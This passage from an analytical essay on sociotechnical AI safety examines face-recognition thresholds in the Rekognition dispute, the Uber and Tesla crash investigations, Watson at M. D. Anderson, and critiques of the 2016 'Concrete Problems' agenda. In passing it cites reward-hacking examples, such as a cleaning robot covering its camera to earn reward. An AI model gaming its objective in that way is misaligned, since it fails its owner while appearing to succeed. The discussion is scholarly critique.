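| 99% | Route Fifty: Amazon's rerun, with about 30 times as many faces as the ACLU used | None |
| 99% | AWS: photos from parliamentary websites against 1 million images | None |

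Raising the threshold removes false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. Patrick Grother, who ran face recognition tests for the American standards agency NIST, described this trade-off to Route Fifty. Software that never reported a match would also have scored zero false positives, so that score doesn't show how many true matches were missed. The ACLU's test could not measure missed matches because it contained no true ones, and AWS's account of its 2019 test gives no figure for them.

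The racial disparity is harder to interpret. Eleven of the 28 mismatched members were people of colour, and the software mismatched about one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the others. If false matches were random across members, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 1.5 per cent of such tests. But Dobbe and colleagues point out that the ACLU did not explain how it had assembled the arrest photos. If people of colour were overrepresented in the database, members of colour had more potential lookalikes in it and could have attracted more false matches even from software that was equally accurate for every group. But police forces also search arrest photos, so residents could face the same disparity whatever its cause. In Comparitech's test, half of the 12 people mismatched at 90 per cent or higher were not white.

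A threshold that works for one database may also fail for a larger one. AWS cites tests by the laboratory iBeta, which used clear, well-lit photos and a threshold of 95. In each of six demographic groups, the software rejected at least 99.99988 per cent of pairs that showed different people. The lowest score corresponds to about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. At that rate, a search through 25,000 photos would produce a false match about 3 per cent of the time, and a search through a million would produce more than one on average.

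All of this is technical. Testers can measure how many false and missed matches each threshold produces, for each group, with the photos and database that a police force actually uses. A developer who had those figures could look for the threshold *t* that minimises the total harm

*L*(*t*) = *a* · *F*(*t*) + *b* · *M*(*t*)

where *F* is the number of false matches, *M* is the number of missed ones, and *a* and *b* express how bad each kind of error is. But no test can supply *a* and *b*. Snow described an elderly woman whom San Francisco police forced to kneel at gunpoint after a licence-plate reader made a mistake, while Wood wrote of finding lost children. A conscientious legislator might well find these harms to be on a par, which makes the threshold a hard choice in Chang's sense.

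The separate dispute over whether the police should search faces at all is a political conflict, not a case of parity, and greater accuracy would not end it. Snow also warned that face surveillance could deter people from protesting or practising their religion, and a system that made no mistakes might deter them more.

Amazon let its customers choose the threshold, and its advice to them changed. According to the ACLU's timeline, a June 2017 blog post by Amazon and Washington County used 85 per cent. On 26 July 2018 the company said it advised police to use at least 95 per cent, and a day later it said 99. The Washington County sheriff's office told Gizmodo that it did not set or use a threshold.

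That is not necessarily reckless. Grother told Route Fifty that investigators with time to check a ranked list of candidates can set the threshold close to zero, as Maryland officials could when a man suspected of a newspaper shooting refused to give his name. A high threshold is needed when there are too many searches for staff to check. *About-Face*, from the watchdog organisation POGO, describes a live camera system, then on trial in Orlando, that shows police only the closest match. The right threshold depends on how many people review the results and what they do next. Amazon seemed to accept that someone else could make the decision, since AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* quotes Wood as saying the government could reasonably specify a confidence level for police.

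### Leaving or objecting

Once a system is running, Dobbe and colleagues want people to have both "exit", the ability to leave without penalty, and "voice", the ability to raise concerns that the operators will consider. The terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman and correspond to treating people as consumers and as citizens, respectively. For Rekognition, they suggested in the preprint that Amazon might let vulnerable groups opt out of a publicly operated system, or require private contractors to pass on a user agreement to everyone whose data they use.

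Exit does little for the people in this case, so those who object to a system like Rekognition depend on voice. A customer can delete a photo app, but Rekognition can falsely match someone who has never heard of it. An opt-out from police searches would be impractical, because the person the police are looking for could use it too.

Voice relies on Elizabeth Anderson's idea of dissent as feedback. In her view, dissent keeps a majority in check and also makes a decision experimental. A developer who accepted this would give people ways to object before, during and after the main design decisions. If the parties still could not agree, the developer should keep the option of not building the system.

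Many people objected to Amazon selling Rekognition to police. By the end of June 2018, the ACLU and its partners had delivered a petition with over 150,000 signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations, 19 investor groups had written to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, and employees had asked him to stop the sales. After the test, two of the wrongly matched members of Congress, Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, demanded a meeting with Bezos, according to the ACLU. Amazon responded by recommending a higher threshold and continued to sell the software to police.

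Amazon did not pause sales of face recognition to police until June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence. It extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021 (ACLU, 2021). The pause came close to the option of not building, though it covered only one use. But the pressure came from campaigners and street protests, which were hardly the kind of feedback channel that Dobbe and colleagues had in mind.

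The pause is also narrow. When a Justice Department disclosure raised questions about the FBI, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in it indicated a violation and that the moratorium covers only face comparison by police in criminal investigations. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* relayed a report by *The Guardian* in November 2026 that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud platform for facial recognition and analysis of images of Palestinians. People in such photographs have no contract they could cancel, and they cannot vote in the country that runs the system.

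### Reward Reports and driverless cars

Gilbert later helped turn part of the framework into a document that developers can fill in. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Gilbert and several colleagues, covers systems that learn by trial and error from a reward and may keep changing after release. In a Reward Report, developers record what they chose to optimise and why, how affected people can seek redress, how the team evaluates the system, and what events should trigger a revision. They update the report whenever they change the system, so outsiders can see when the objective changed and challenge it.

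Gilbert's group illustrated the format with sample reports on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. These show that the format can describe real systems, but not that any company has changed a design because of such a report.

In another 2022 paper, *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gilbert and colleagues argued that driverless cars would affect the whole transport system as well as the safety of individual journeys, and that designers should plan for those wider effects. For example, a fleet might save its passengers time by cutting through a quiet street, making things worse for residents who never ride in it. The weights for comfort and progress in each car's software would not account for those residents. Like the Reward Reports, this is a proposal, and its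 value depends on whether developers or regulators adopt it.

### Whose dissent prevails, and when does deliberation end?

The framework gives developers good questions but no rule for deciding whose objection should win. Dobbe and colleagues come closest with their test, which determines what to settle in advance by whether a disagreement would prevent the system from operating successfully. A sheriff may think Rekognition is successful when it produces leads, while the ACLU objected in part to what it would do if it worked. Developers can't use the test to sort these disagreements until someone decides what counts as success, which was one of the things in dispute.

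Dobbe and colleagues also do not specify how much dissent should stop a developer from building a system. If one objector were enough, almost any system could be blocked, including one that most of the people affected wanted. If the developer decides, everyone else can only advise. Dobbe and colleagues recognize this danger and call for democratic structures whose oversight has "the teeth" to respond to hazards, especially where companies and governments run the systems. In effect, they leave political institutions to set the missing rule, since these at least have procedures for reaching a decision when people still disagree.

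They say deliberation never ends. They quote the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who wrote that social problems are never solved but only "re-solved", and they call deliberation the goal of AI safety as well as a means to it. A legislature can work this way because it can pass a law now and amend it later. But delay favours whoever benefits from the status quo. Washington County was already using Rekognition in 2017, three years before Amazon's pause. In one of those years, more than 150 officers ran over a thousand searches, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*.

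A rule about who has to wait would change those incentives. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill containing such a rule, which American lawmakers revived in September 2026. Under the bill, federal agencies would have to persuade Congress to explicitly authorise biometric systems before using them.

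## What did real accidents show about the 2016 research agenda?

In their 2020 workshop paper, Raji and Dobbe complained that few studies that listed AI safety problems had checked them against real deployments and disasters. They took three of the 2016 agenda's five problems, found real cases that fitted each, and asked what had gone wrong. They concluded that investigators rarely blamed a technical malfunction, and that the trouble usually lay in how users and other people interacted with the system.

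| Problem from 2016 | Cases | What Raji and Dobbe thought the agenda missed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona (2018) and a Tesla crash near Williston, Florida (2016) | People who were supposed to supervise the car stopped paying attention |
| Negative side effects | The Netflix Prize, and the labour, data and energy that go into building AI | Companies may know about a harm and accept it, or cause it before the system runs |
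| Scalable oversight | IBM Watson at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston | Some tasks don't suit machine learning because developers can't get the right data |

Federal investigators examined both crashes in detail. Their findings support much of what Raji and Dobbe wrote about the crashes, but not what the paper gives as the official cause of the one in Tempe.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

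On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following sequence.

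| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None; the car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
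| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The software detects an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

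The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along it. But the software discarded the earlier positions every time the classification changed, and it assumed that any object it could not identify was stationary. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, some standing still and some moving along the neighbouring lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

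Uber's rules for emergency braking made the crash worse. If avoiding a collision required braking above a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, so the car would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

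Uber's engineers were trading false alarms against missed dangers, like the designers who set the threshold for a face match. They relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and followed its design, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did when it shut down the engines.

The Volvo also had its own automatic braking system, which could detect pedestrians. The system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking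 system on.

That left only the operator to prevent the crash, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and had looked down 23 times in the final three minutes. She last looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed.

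Research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two employees in each car to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log events. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors told investigators they rarely watched the recordings.

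### The "official cause"

Raji and Dobbe misreported the NTSB's findings when they wrote that it had declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the crash. The NTSB's probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the software. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It described all three as consequences of an inadequate safety culture. It also named two contributing factors outside the company: the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, with her judgement probably impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

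The mistake was common. *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, in the trade publication ISHN, also identified safety culture as the "major culprit". The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, may have encouraged this reading. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he opened the meeting on the crash by calling the behaviour of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem, the ineffective safety culture". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) repeated the error by listing safety culture among the probable causes of fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla.

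The error matters because Raji and Dobbe used the NTSB's authority to rank the causes. It does less to undermine their account of how the crash happened. The NTSB found that Uber's safety culture had created the conditions for the operator's long distraction. It made six recommendations, all to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber, which it told to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. None concerned the operator's conduct alone. The recommendations show where investigators thought a change would help, but they don't prove that organisations were the main cause, because an agency that hopes to prevent the next crash has little reason to address one individual.

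Raji and Dobbe also drew too sharp a line between engineering failures and a lack of safety measures. They wrote that the failure to identify the pedestrian was not the NTSB's direct focus. But the NTSB criticised the braking rules and found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of the software's known limitations. Before it resumed testing, Uber changed the software to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and it gradually removed the one-second delay. The NTSB thought some of these changes could have altered the outcome. Either a better model or a more attentive company might have saved the woman's life, and managers had helped decide how good the software needed to be before it went on the road.

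The crash also doesn't fit the 2016 definition of an accident well, because that definition requires harmful and unexpected results. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, objected to the word "accident" because everything about the sequence was predictable except the exact time and place. Uber's operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. Uber knew the software would sometimes fail and had decided who would deal with the failures. A researcher who looks only for surprising behaviour could overlook that decision.

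### Who was exploring?

In the 2016 agenda, safe exploration concerns machines that learn by trying things out, which the Uber car was not doing when it hit the woman. Raji and Dobbe in effect treated the company as the explorer, because it had put an unfinished product on public roads to collect data. This is a serious objection to road testing, since pedestrians and other drivers bear some of the risk without having agreed to. But the crash is poor evidence about whether research on safe exploration, in the agenda's sense, would make machines safer.

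The Tesla crash fits the category even less well. On 7 May 2016, a lorry near Williston turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car passed under the trailer, killing the driver, who was using Autopilot. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Raji and Dobbe described both products as effectively in public beta-testing, and noted that Tesla trains new models on data from its customers' cars. But Tesla had sold this car to a customer, and nothing suggests that the software was experimenting.

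The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributes to overreliance on automation. Raji and Dobbe discuss the overreliance but leave out the lorry driver. They also describe the Tesla driver as "bewildered and terrified" and unprepared to act. The NTSB's findings do not support this description. The drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, the Tesla driver neither braked nor steered, and investigators could not determine why he was inattentive.

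Raji and Dobbe repeat the press explanation that the software could not tell the white side of the trailer from the sky. The NTSB gave a more basic explanation, that Tesla had not designed the system to detect traffic crossing its path. None of the dozen manufacturers surveyed by the federal road safety regulator said their automatic braking was designed for such collisions. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autopilot only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere.

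Autopilot used steering wheel movements to check whether the driver was paying attention. In the 37 minutes it was on, it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, each time after a warning. The NTSB judged steering wheel movement a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage for long periods and use the automation where Tesla had advised against it.

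A safety researcher using the 2016 list would more naturally classify this crash as a case of distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe left out. Amodei and colleagues wanted a machine to recognise when its surroundings differed from those it had trained in. The NTSB similarly recommended that manufacturers add safeguards to confine the automation to the conditions it was designed for. Research similar to what the agenda proposed might have helped in this case.

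Both crashes, however, reveal a gap in the agenda's treatment of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues were concerned that frequent human checks would be too expensive. They proposed, for example, that a system might receive its true reward only a small fraction of the time and learn to predict it from signals that are easier to obtain. In Tempe and Williston, a person sat in the car for the whole journey and could have supervised it throughout, but both people stopped watching. Training a machine to need fewer human checks does not solve this problem, and may make it worse if the supervisor pays less attention as the machine improves.

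### Side effects that somebody chose

Raji and Dobbe used the Netflix Prize as their example of side effects. In this contest, Netflix released subscribers' film ratings so that outsiders could improve its recommendations. Researchers showed how to identify people in the anonymized data, and subscribers brought a class action, *Doe v. Netflix*. Netflix cancelled a contest after the lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe pointed out that American law protects records of what people watch more strongly than most other personal data, which gave the subscribers a way to challenge the company. They doubted that Netflix would otherwise have given up a chance to make its recommendations more accurate. By contrast, they wrote, screen addiction among young people carried less legal risk and had not meaningfully changed what companies did.

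People at Netflix, not the recommendation software, published the ratings, and the 2016 agenda had explicitly left privacy to other researchers. The case therefore can't show that the agenda's methods fail at their intended purpose, but it does undermine the assumption behind them that the designer would rather avoid the side effect. An engineer who doesn't want a robot to break vases will welcome a way of penalising breakages, but a company that profits from exposing its customers' data or keeping teenagers on their phones has no such reason to use the method, however well it works. Raji and Dobbe called for attention to this imbalance of power between the people who control a system and those it affects.

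They then extended the idea of a side effect to what they called harms of production, which occur regardless of what the finished system does. Companies pay people poorly to label large amounts of data, some of it graphic. Face recognition developers collect millions of face images for training and testing. Large-scale computing also uses energy that contributes to climate change.

The 2016 proposals would miss such harms because of how they measure an agent's effects. The simplest penalty depends on how much the world has changed since the robot began work. By then, people have already labelled the data and burned the fuel, so those harms are in the baseline and add nothing to the penalty. Comparing the robot's actions with doing nothing doesn't help either, because the company has built the robot in both cases. A measure of an agent's effects can include the harm done in making the agent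 only if its baseline is set before that harm occurs.

Under Leveson's definition, these harms are safety problems if stakeholders regard them as unacceptable losses. But if every harm in an industry's supply chain is a safety problem, "safety" covers nearly everything that could be wrong with the industry and no longer helps engineers decide which hazards to control. Existing labour and environmental law may deal with some of these harms more effectively. Raji and Dobbe do not say which of them AI safety should cover.

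### Watson and the cancer patients

In the third case, M. D. Anderson spent $62 million over five years trying to use IBM's Watson software to advise on cancer treatment, then dropped the project. Raji and Dobbe argued that privacy law had kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained Watson on official guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to help doctors, and it could not keep up with new treatments.

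The main example was a new drug for tumours with a particular genetic mutation, wherever in the body they grew. American regulators approved it in 2018 based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

The Watson case has more in common with scalable oversight than the crashes have with safe exploration. Doctors care about whether patients get better, which takes a long time to find out, so the developers used published advice as a substitute. In the agenda's terms, they had a readily available proxy and little access to the true objective. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a system could learn when to trust such proxies if it occasionally saw the real reward. That would not have worked for Watson if the law had ruled out even occasional access to patients'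 results. The developers would then have needed a legal agreement with hospitals and patients, or a different task. Raji and Dobbe preferred a different task and pointed to IBM's genomics project, which analysed structured genetic data. They called it the most successful Watson launch up to that time.

This account has problems with its dates and sources. Raji and Dobbe attribute the programme's shutdown to Watson's inability to adapt, but their source for the shutdown dates from 2017 and their example of that inability dates from 2018. They also cite a University of Texas review for the finding that Watson fell short of medicine's "gold standard", but according to its title, the review dealt with procurement procedures, which makes it weak evidence about medical performance.

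The explanation based on privacy law is also doubtful. In 2022, Raji and colleagues wrote that IBM had struggled to extract reliable information, such as the order of treatments, from the records of leukaemia patients at M. D. Anderson. If developers had the records but could not make sense of them, the obstacle was data quality, not the law. Raji and colleagues described the use of invented patients, which led to "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, as a separate instance. Their paper also confuses M. D. Anderson with Memorial Sloan Kettering, another cancer hospital.

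Raji and Dobbe also report no harm to anyone from Watson at M. D. Anderson. By their account, no physician trusted it enough to use it on actual patients. The hospital lost a great deal of money, but its doctors' caution prevented anything worse. The case lends some support to the 2016 agenda's remark that systems which only make recommendations have limited potential to cause harm, at least when the advice goes to an expert who is free to ignore it.

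### How much the cases prove

Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety researchers should study errors in engineering practice, from defining a task to maintaining the finished system, as well as flaws in theory. They also concluded that researchers should check their lists of problems against real cases. Finally, they called on researchers to look beyond whether a system does what its designers intended, consider everyone it affects, and give those people meaningful ways to dissent.

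The paper offers these as themes for discussion and describes itself as an initial investigation. Even so, its evidence is thin. Raji and Dobbe looked for cases that fitted each of their chosen problems, and they don't explain why they preferred these cases to others. A handful of cases can show that a certain kind of accident happens, but not how often, yet they wrote that reports "hardly ever" attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. Transport investigators are also expected to examine how companies manage safety, so their reports will tend to mention management, whereas a study that relied only on software logs would find more faults in software.

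The choice of cases strengthens the critics' argument in one respect, because they looked for cases that seemed to match the agenda's own descriptions rather than obviously institutional scandals. The NTSB still found that the person supervising was inattentive in both crashes and, in Tempe, that the company had not overseen that person. A sceptic could answer that the cases matched the agenda poorly to begin with, at least for safe exploration.

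Leaving out two of the five problems also made the agenda look less relevant than it was. Besides the Williston crash, failures described in later work by Raji's own group resemble distributional shift. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) discusses a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested the model and found that its risk estimates transferred poorly to other hospitals. The paper also describes vision models that fail when the lighting changes.

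Amodei and colleagues gave their own commercial example of reward hacking. If a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, they get more clicks and seem even more popular, until a brief burst of interest becomes permanent dominance. Raji and Dobbe could have used this example to support their third conclusion. Amodei and colleagues wrote that companies could spot and replace such broken systems, with "only … a temporary loss of revenue". They counted the company's lost revenue but not any effect the advertisements had on the people who saw them.

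The strongest defence of the 2016 agenda is that it never tried to explain every accident. It listed technical problems and openly left neighbouring fields to others, which does not imply that other safety work is unnecessary. Amodei and colleagues also warned that methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each deployed system might fail. That warning partly supports the critics' first conclusion, and the agenda's definition of an accident already included errors of implementation.

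"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also predicted that the problems it described would grow as systems became more autonomous. It said that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that developers could correct it without much harm, so crashes in 2016 and 2018 can't refute its prediction about later systems.

This defence works better for the agenda's narrow definition of an accident than for its broad one. A research programme is entitled to study only mistakes in machine learning, as the narrow definition does. But the broad definition covers any harmful and unexpected result of a deployed system, and Amodei and colleagues looked for faults only in the objective, the data, the model and the learning process. Their categories leave out causes such as a decision to remove the second employee from a test car. They also noted that people often called all work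 on reducing accident risk "AI safety", so readers could easily mistake their list of machine learning problems for an outline of the whole subject.

The critics' evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one they made. Solving all five problems would not be enough to make deployed systems safe, because people also have to supervise the systems, decide when they are ready and bear the consequences, and the agenda has no categories for failures in those activities. But the cases do not show that the five problems were the wrong ones to study. In Tempe, better prediction of a pedestrian's movements would have been useful whatever the company's safety culture.

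### Products that do not work

By most accounts, Watson could not do the job it was given at M. D. Anderson, which is a simpler problem than any of the five in the 2016 agenda. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji and colleagues argued that such failures are widespread and that researchers, journalists and policymakers overlook them. A product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its harms. Raji and colleagues also argued that regulators could use ordinary consumer protection and product liability law against broken products without first resolving difficult questions about discrimination or ethics.

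Raji and colleagues drew their evidence from a public database of AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped compile. They began with over 800 cases and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the reported harm was caused by the failure of technology that was supposed to be AI, machine learning or otherwise data-driven. They labelled each case by what had gone wrong, then revised and merged the labels over several rounds into four main groups.

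| Kind of failure | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No plausible link exists between the data and what the system predicts, or the necessary data don't exist | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation or missing safety features | An Idaho formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors |
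| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks or unexpected uses | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's face recognition searches |
| Communication failures | False, exaggerated or misleading claims about what a product can do | ScaleFactor sold accounting software, but human accountants did most of the work |

These cases are stronger evidence than Watson against the 2016 remark about recommendations. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, the company that ran English tests for foreign students used voice recognition to look for cheating and classified about 34,000 of 58,459 tests (58 per cent) as invalid. The Home Office began to cancel visas although it lacked the expertise to check the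 results. Some 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, though only some of those who won did so by disproving the accusation. These systems did serious harm without controlling any robots or vehicles, because officials acted on their output.

The study can't reliably be used to estimate how often AI fails. Its 283 cases were selected for failure from a database of controversies, which contains few products that worked without controversy. Raji and colleagues don't say how many cases they excluded because the technology had worked but still done harm, or how many fall into each of the four groups. They illustrate the categories with well-known examples, some from other sources, so the study is better read as a catalogue of the ways AI products fail than as a survey.

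Raji and colleagues also used the argument against fears that people would lose control of very intelligent machines. They wrote that worries about misspecified objectives and alignment presume that the industry can already get a system to carry out any objective it clearly states. They called such worries "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's publicity.

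This argument overstates how capable a system must be to do damage by pursuing the wrong objective. The system needs only to be competent at its task, and an advertising system can be good at getting clicks without being good at anything else. Two of the 2016 problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, concern systems that fail because they have not learned enough, so the agenda hardly assumed that AI worked. The argument is stronger against scenarios in which a machine outwits all human opposition, because those require great ability. Raji and colleagues were describing the industry of 2022, and AI has become far more capable since.

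Whether a system works also depends on whose purposes it is meant to serve. Raji and colleagues considered defining functionality as fitness for the intended use, as living up to the vendor's claims, or as meeting stakeholders' expectations, and found each definition unsatisfactory. A cleaning robot that covers its camera to earn its reward meets its formal objective but fails its owner, so reward hacking is both a functional failure and an alignment problem. The two literatures overlap here more than Raji and colleagues acknowledge, and people who worried about advanced AI found their taxonomy useful. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), written for governments by an international panel of experts, reproduced it.

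The study cannot settle the larger dispute about where harm comes from. It focused on how the artefact itself was connected to each failure and set aside what it called infrastructural or environmental "meta" failures, in which the surroundings cause harm through the artefact. That was reasonable for a study of broken products, but it excluded the evidence needed to test whether institutions are the main source of harm. It also drew the boundary tightly around the technology, which Selbst, one of the co-authors, had warned fairness researchers not to do.

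The examples still involve institutional problems. In Idaho, a formula set people's assistance, and the officials who were supposed to review appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. Raji and colleagues classified the case as an engineering failure, an example of both poor implementation and a missing safeguard, but fixing the formula would not have given those officials the power to overrule it.

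## Why did the critics place hazards in institutions and not in models?

Dobbe's handbook chapter gives a general reason for studying people like the Idaho officials who could not overrule a formula. The designers of an AI system rarely control every condition that can lead to an accident. If a hazard depends on how police officers use a forecast, or on whether a court will stop an unfair decision, the designers cannot remove it alone. Someone else has to be responsible for it, so a complete analysis has to cover the surrounding institutions. Dobbe treats software as a major source of hazards, but he thinks many of the constraints that keep those hazards from hurting people have to come from managers, regulators and courts.

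The full chapter, written for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, takes seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. More recently, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) restated Dobbe's case, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also drew on Leveson's work.

| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe concludes for AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, not in its components |
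| Accidents involve the whole sociotechnical system, and a chain of events cannot describe them adequately | Place constraints on people and organisations as well as on software |
| There may be better ways to understand risk than calculating probabilities | Write down the conditions for safe operation in a process model |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Keep the designers', operators' and affected people's pictures of the system in line with one another |
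| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the software's requirements, suppliers and cloud services in the hazard analysis |
| Systems tend to migrate towards higher risk | Watch for change through audits, investigations and reporting systems |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build an organisation in which people can report problems and learn from them |

### Predictive policing and the system's boundary

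According to Leveson, most major accidents occur while a system is operating with high reliability. Dobbe similarly finds that a sound component does not guarantee a safe system in predictive policing, in which police use machine learning to forecast crime. Researchers have proposed metrics and tools for removing bias from the forecasts, but the hazards a designer finds depend on how much of the surrounding system the designer examines.

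| What the designer examines | Hazard that appears | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The forecasts are biased | The developer |
| The model and the officers who use it | Officers use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed | Police commanders |
| The model, the officers and the source of the data | The new arrests become training data for the next model | Commanders and developers together |

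Suppose, with invented figures, that two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime but the police have always sent 60 per cent of their patrols to one of them. If arrests follow patrols, 60 per cent of arrests will happen there too. A model trained on those arrests will forecast the same split for next year. The police will assign patrols to match, and the forecast will be perfectly accurate when judged against the new arrest records. If commanders instead concentrate patrols wherever the forecast is highest, the gap in arrests will widen, and the next model will forecast the wider gap.

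Dobbe writes that the AI's logical components cannot prevent this kind of discrimination. That is a little too strong, because a developer could get a fairer estimate by dividing arrests by hours of patrol. But the developer would first have to look beyond the model to find out where the patrols had been, and the correction would not change how officers treat people once they arrive.

### Constraints and operators

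Investigators often explain an accident as a chain of events that starts with a root cause. Leveson denies that root causes exist, and describes a hospital case in which a nurse did not give a patient a required drug before surgery. In a chain-of-events explanation, the nurse's omission is the root cause. But she had never given the drug in similar cases, no harm had followed, and nobody had told her that this new kind of operation required it. The doctor's handover did not cover the drug, the electronic record did not show who was responsible for giving it, and everyone thought somebody else was doing so. Investigators found this out only after it had happened three times.

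Disciplining the nurse would have left all those conditions in place. Leveson wants investigators to ask why the hospital's controls did not prevent the loss. In this case, the missing constraint might be a rule that no such operation begins until someone confirms the patient has had the drug. Constraints can also be physical, such as different connectors on the tubes for medicine, oxygen and nutrition, so that nobody can join the wrong ones. Dobbe reads the Williston crash the same way, as a sign that Tesla lacked constraints on how long drivers could disengage and where they could rely on the software.

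The nurse's case also shows why Leveson attributes operator error to the operator's surroundings. In hindsight, it is much easier to see what somebody did wrong than why it made sense at the time. Operators routinely depart from written procedures, sometimes to save time and sometimes because they know the work better than the designer does, so an investigator can nearly always find a departure to call an error.

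Dobbe worries that laws requiring human oversight of AI will repeat this mistake. A person who approves a machine's output without real control over it offers little protection but can be blamed for failures, as Uber's operator was in much of the press. Dobbe recommends three of Leveson's design principles: operators should have more than one way to bring the system to a safe state, be able to act in small steps with feedback after each, and be able to see and reverse their errors before serious harm follows.

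### Drift and the Boeing 737 MAX

Safeguards also weaken over time. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen concluded that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and that this drift is predictable enough to manage. Leveson describes how staff skip a step to save time, see no harm result, and conclude that skipping it is safe. They may skip it a hundred times before they meet the conditions in which it was necessary. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with changes in how operators worked, caused a patient to receive a massive overdose.

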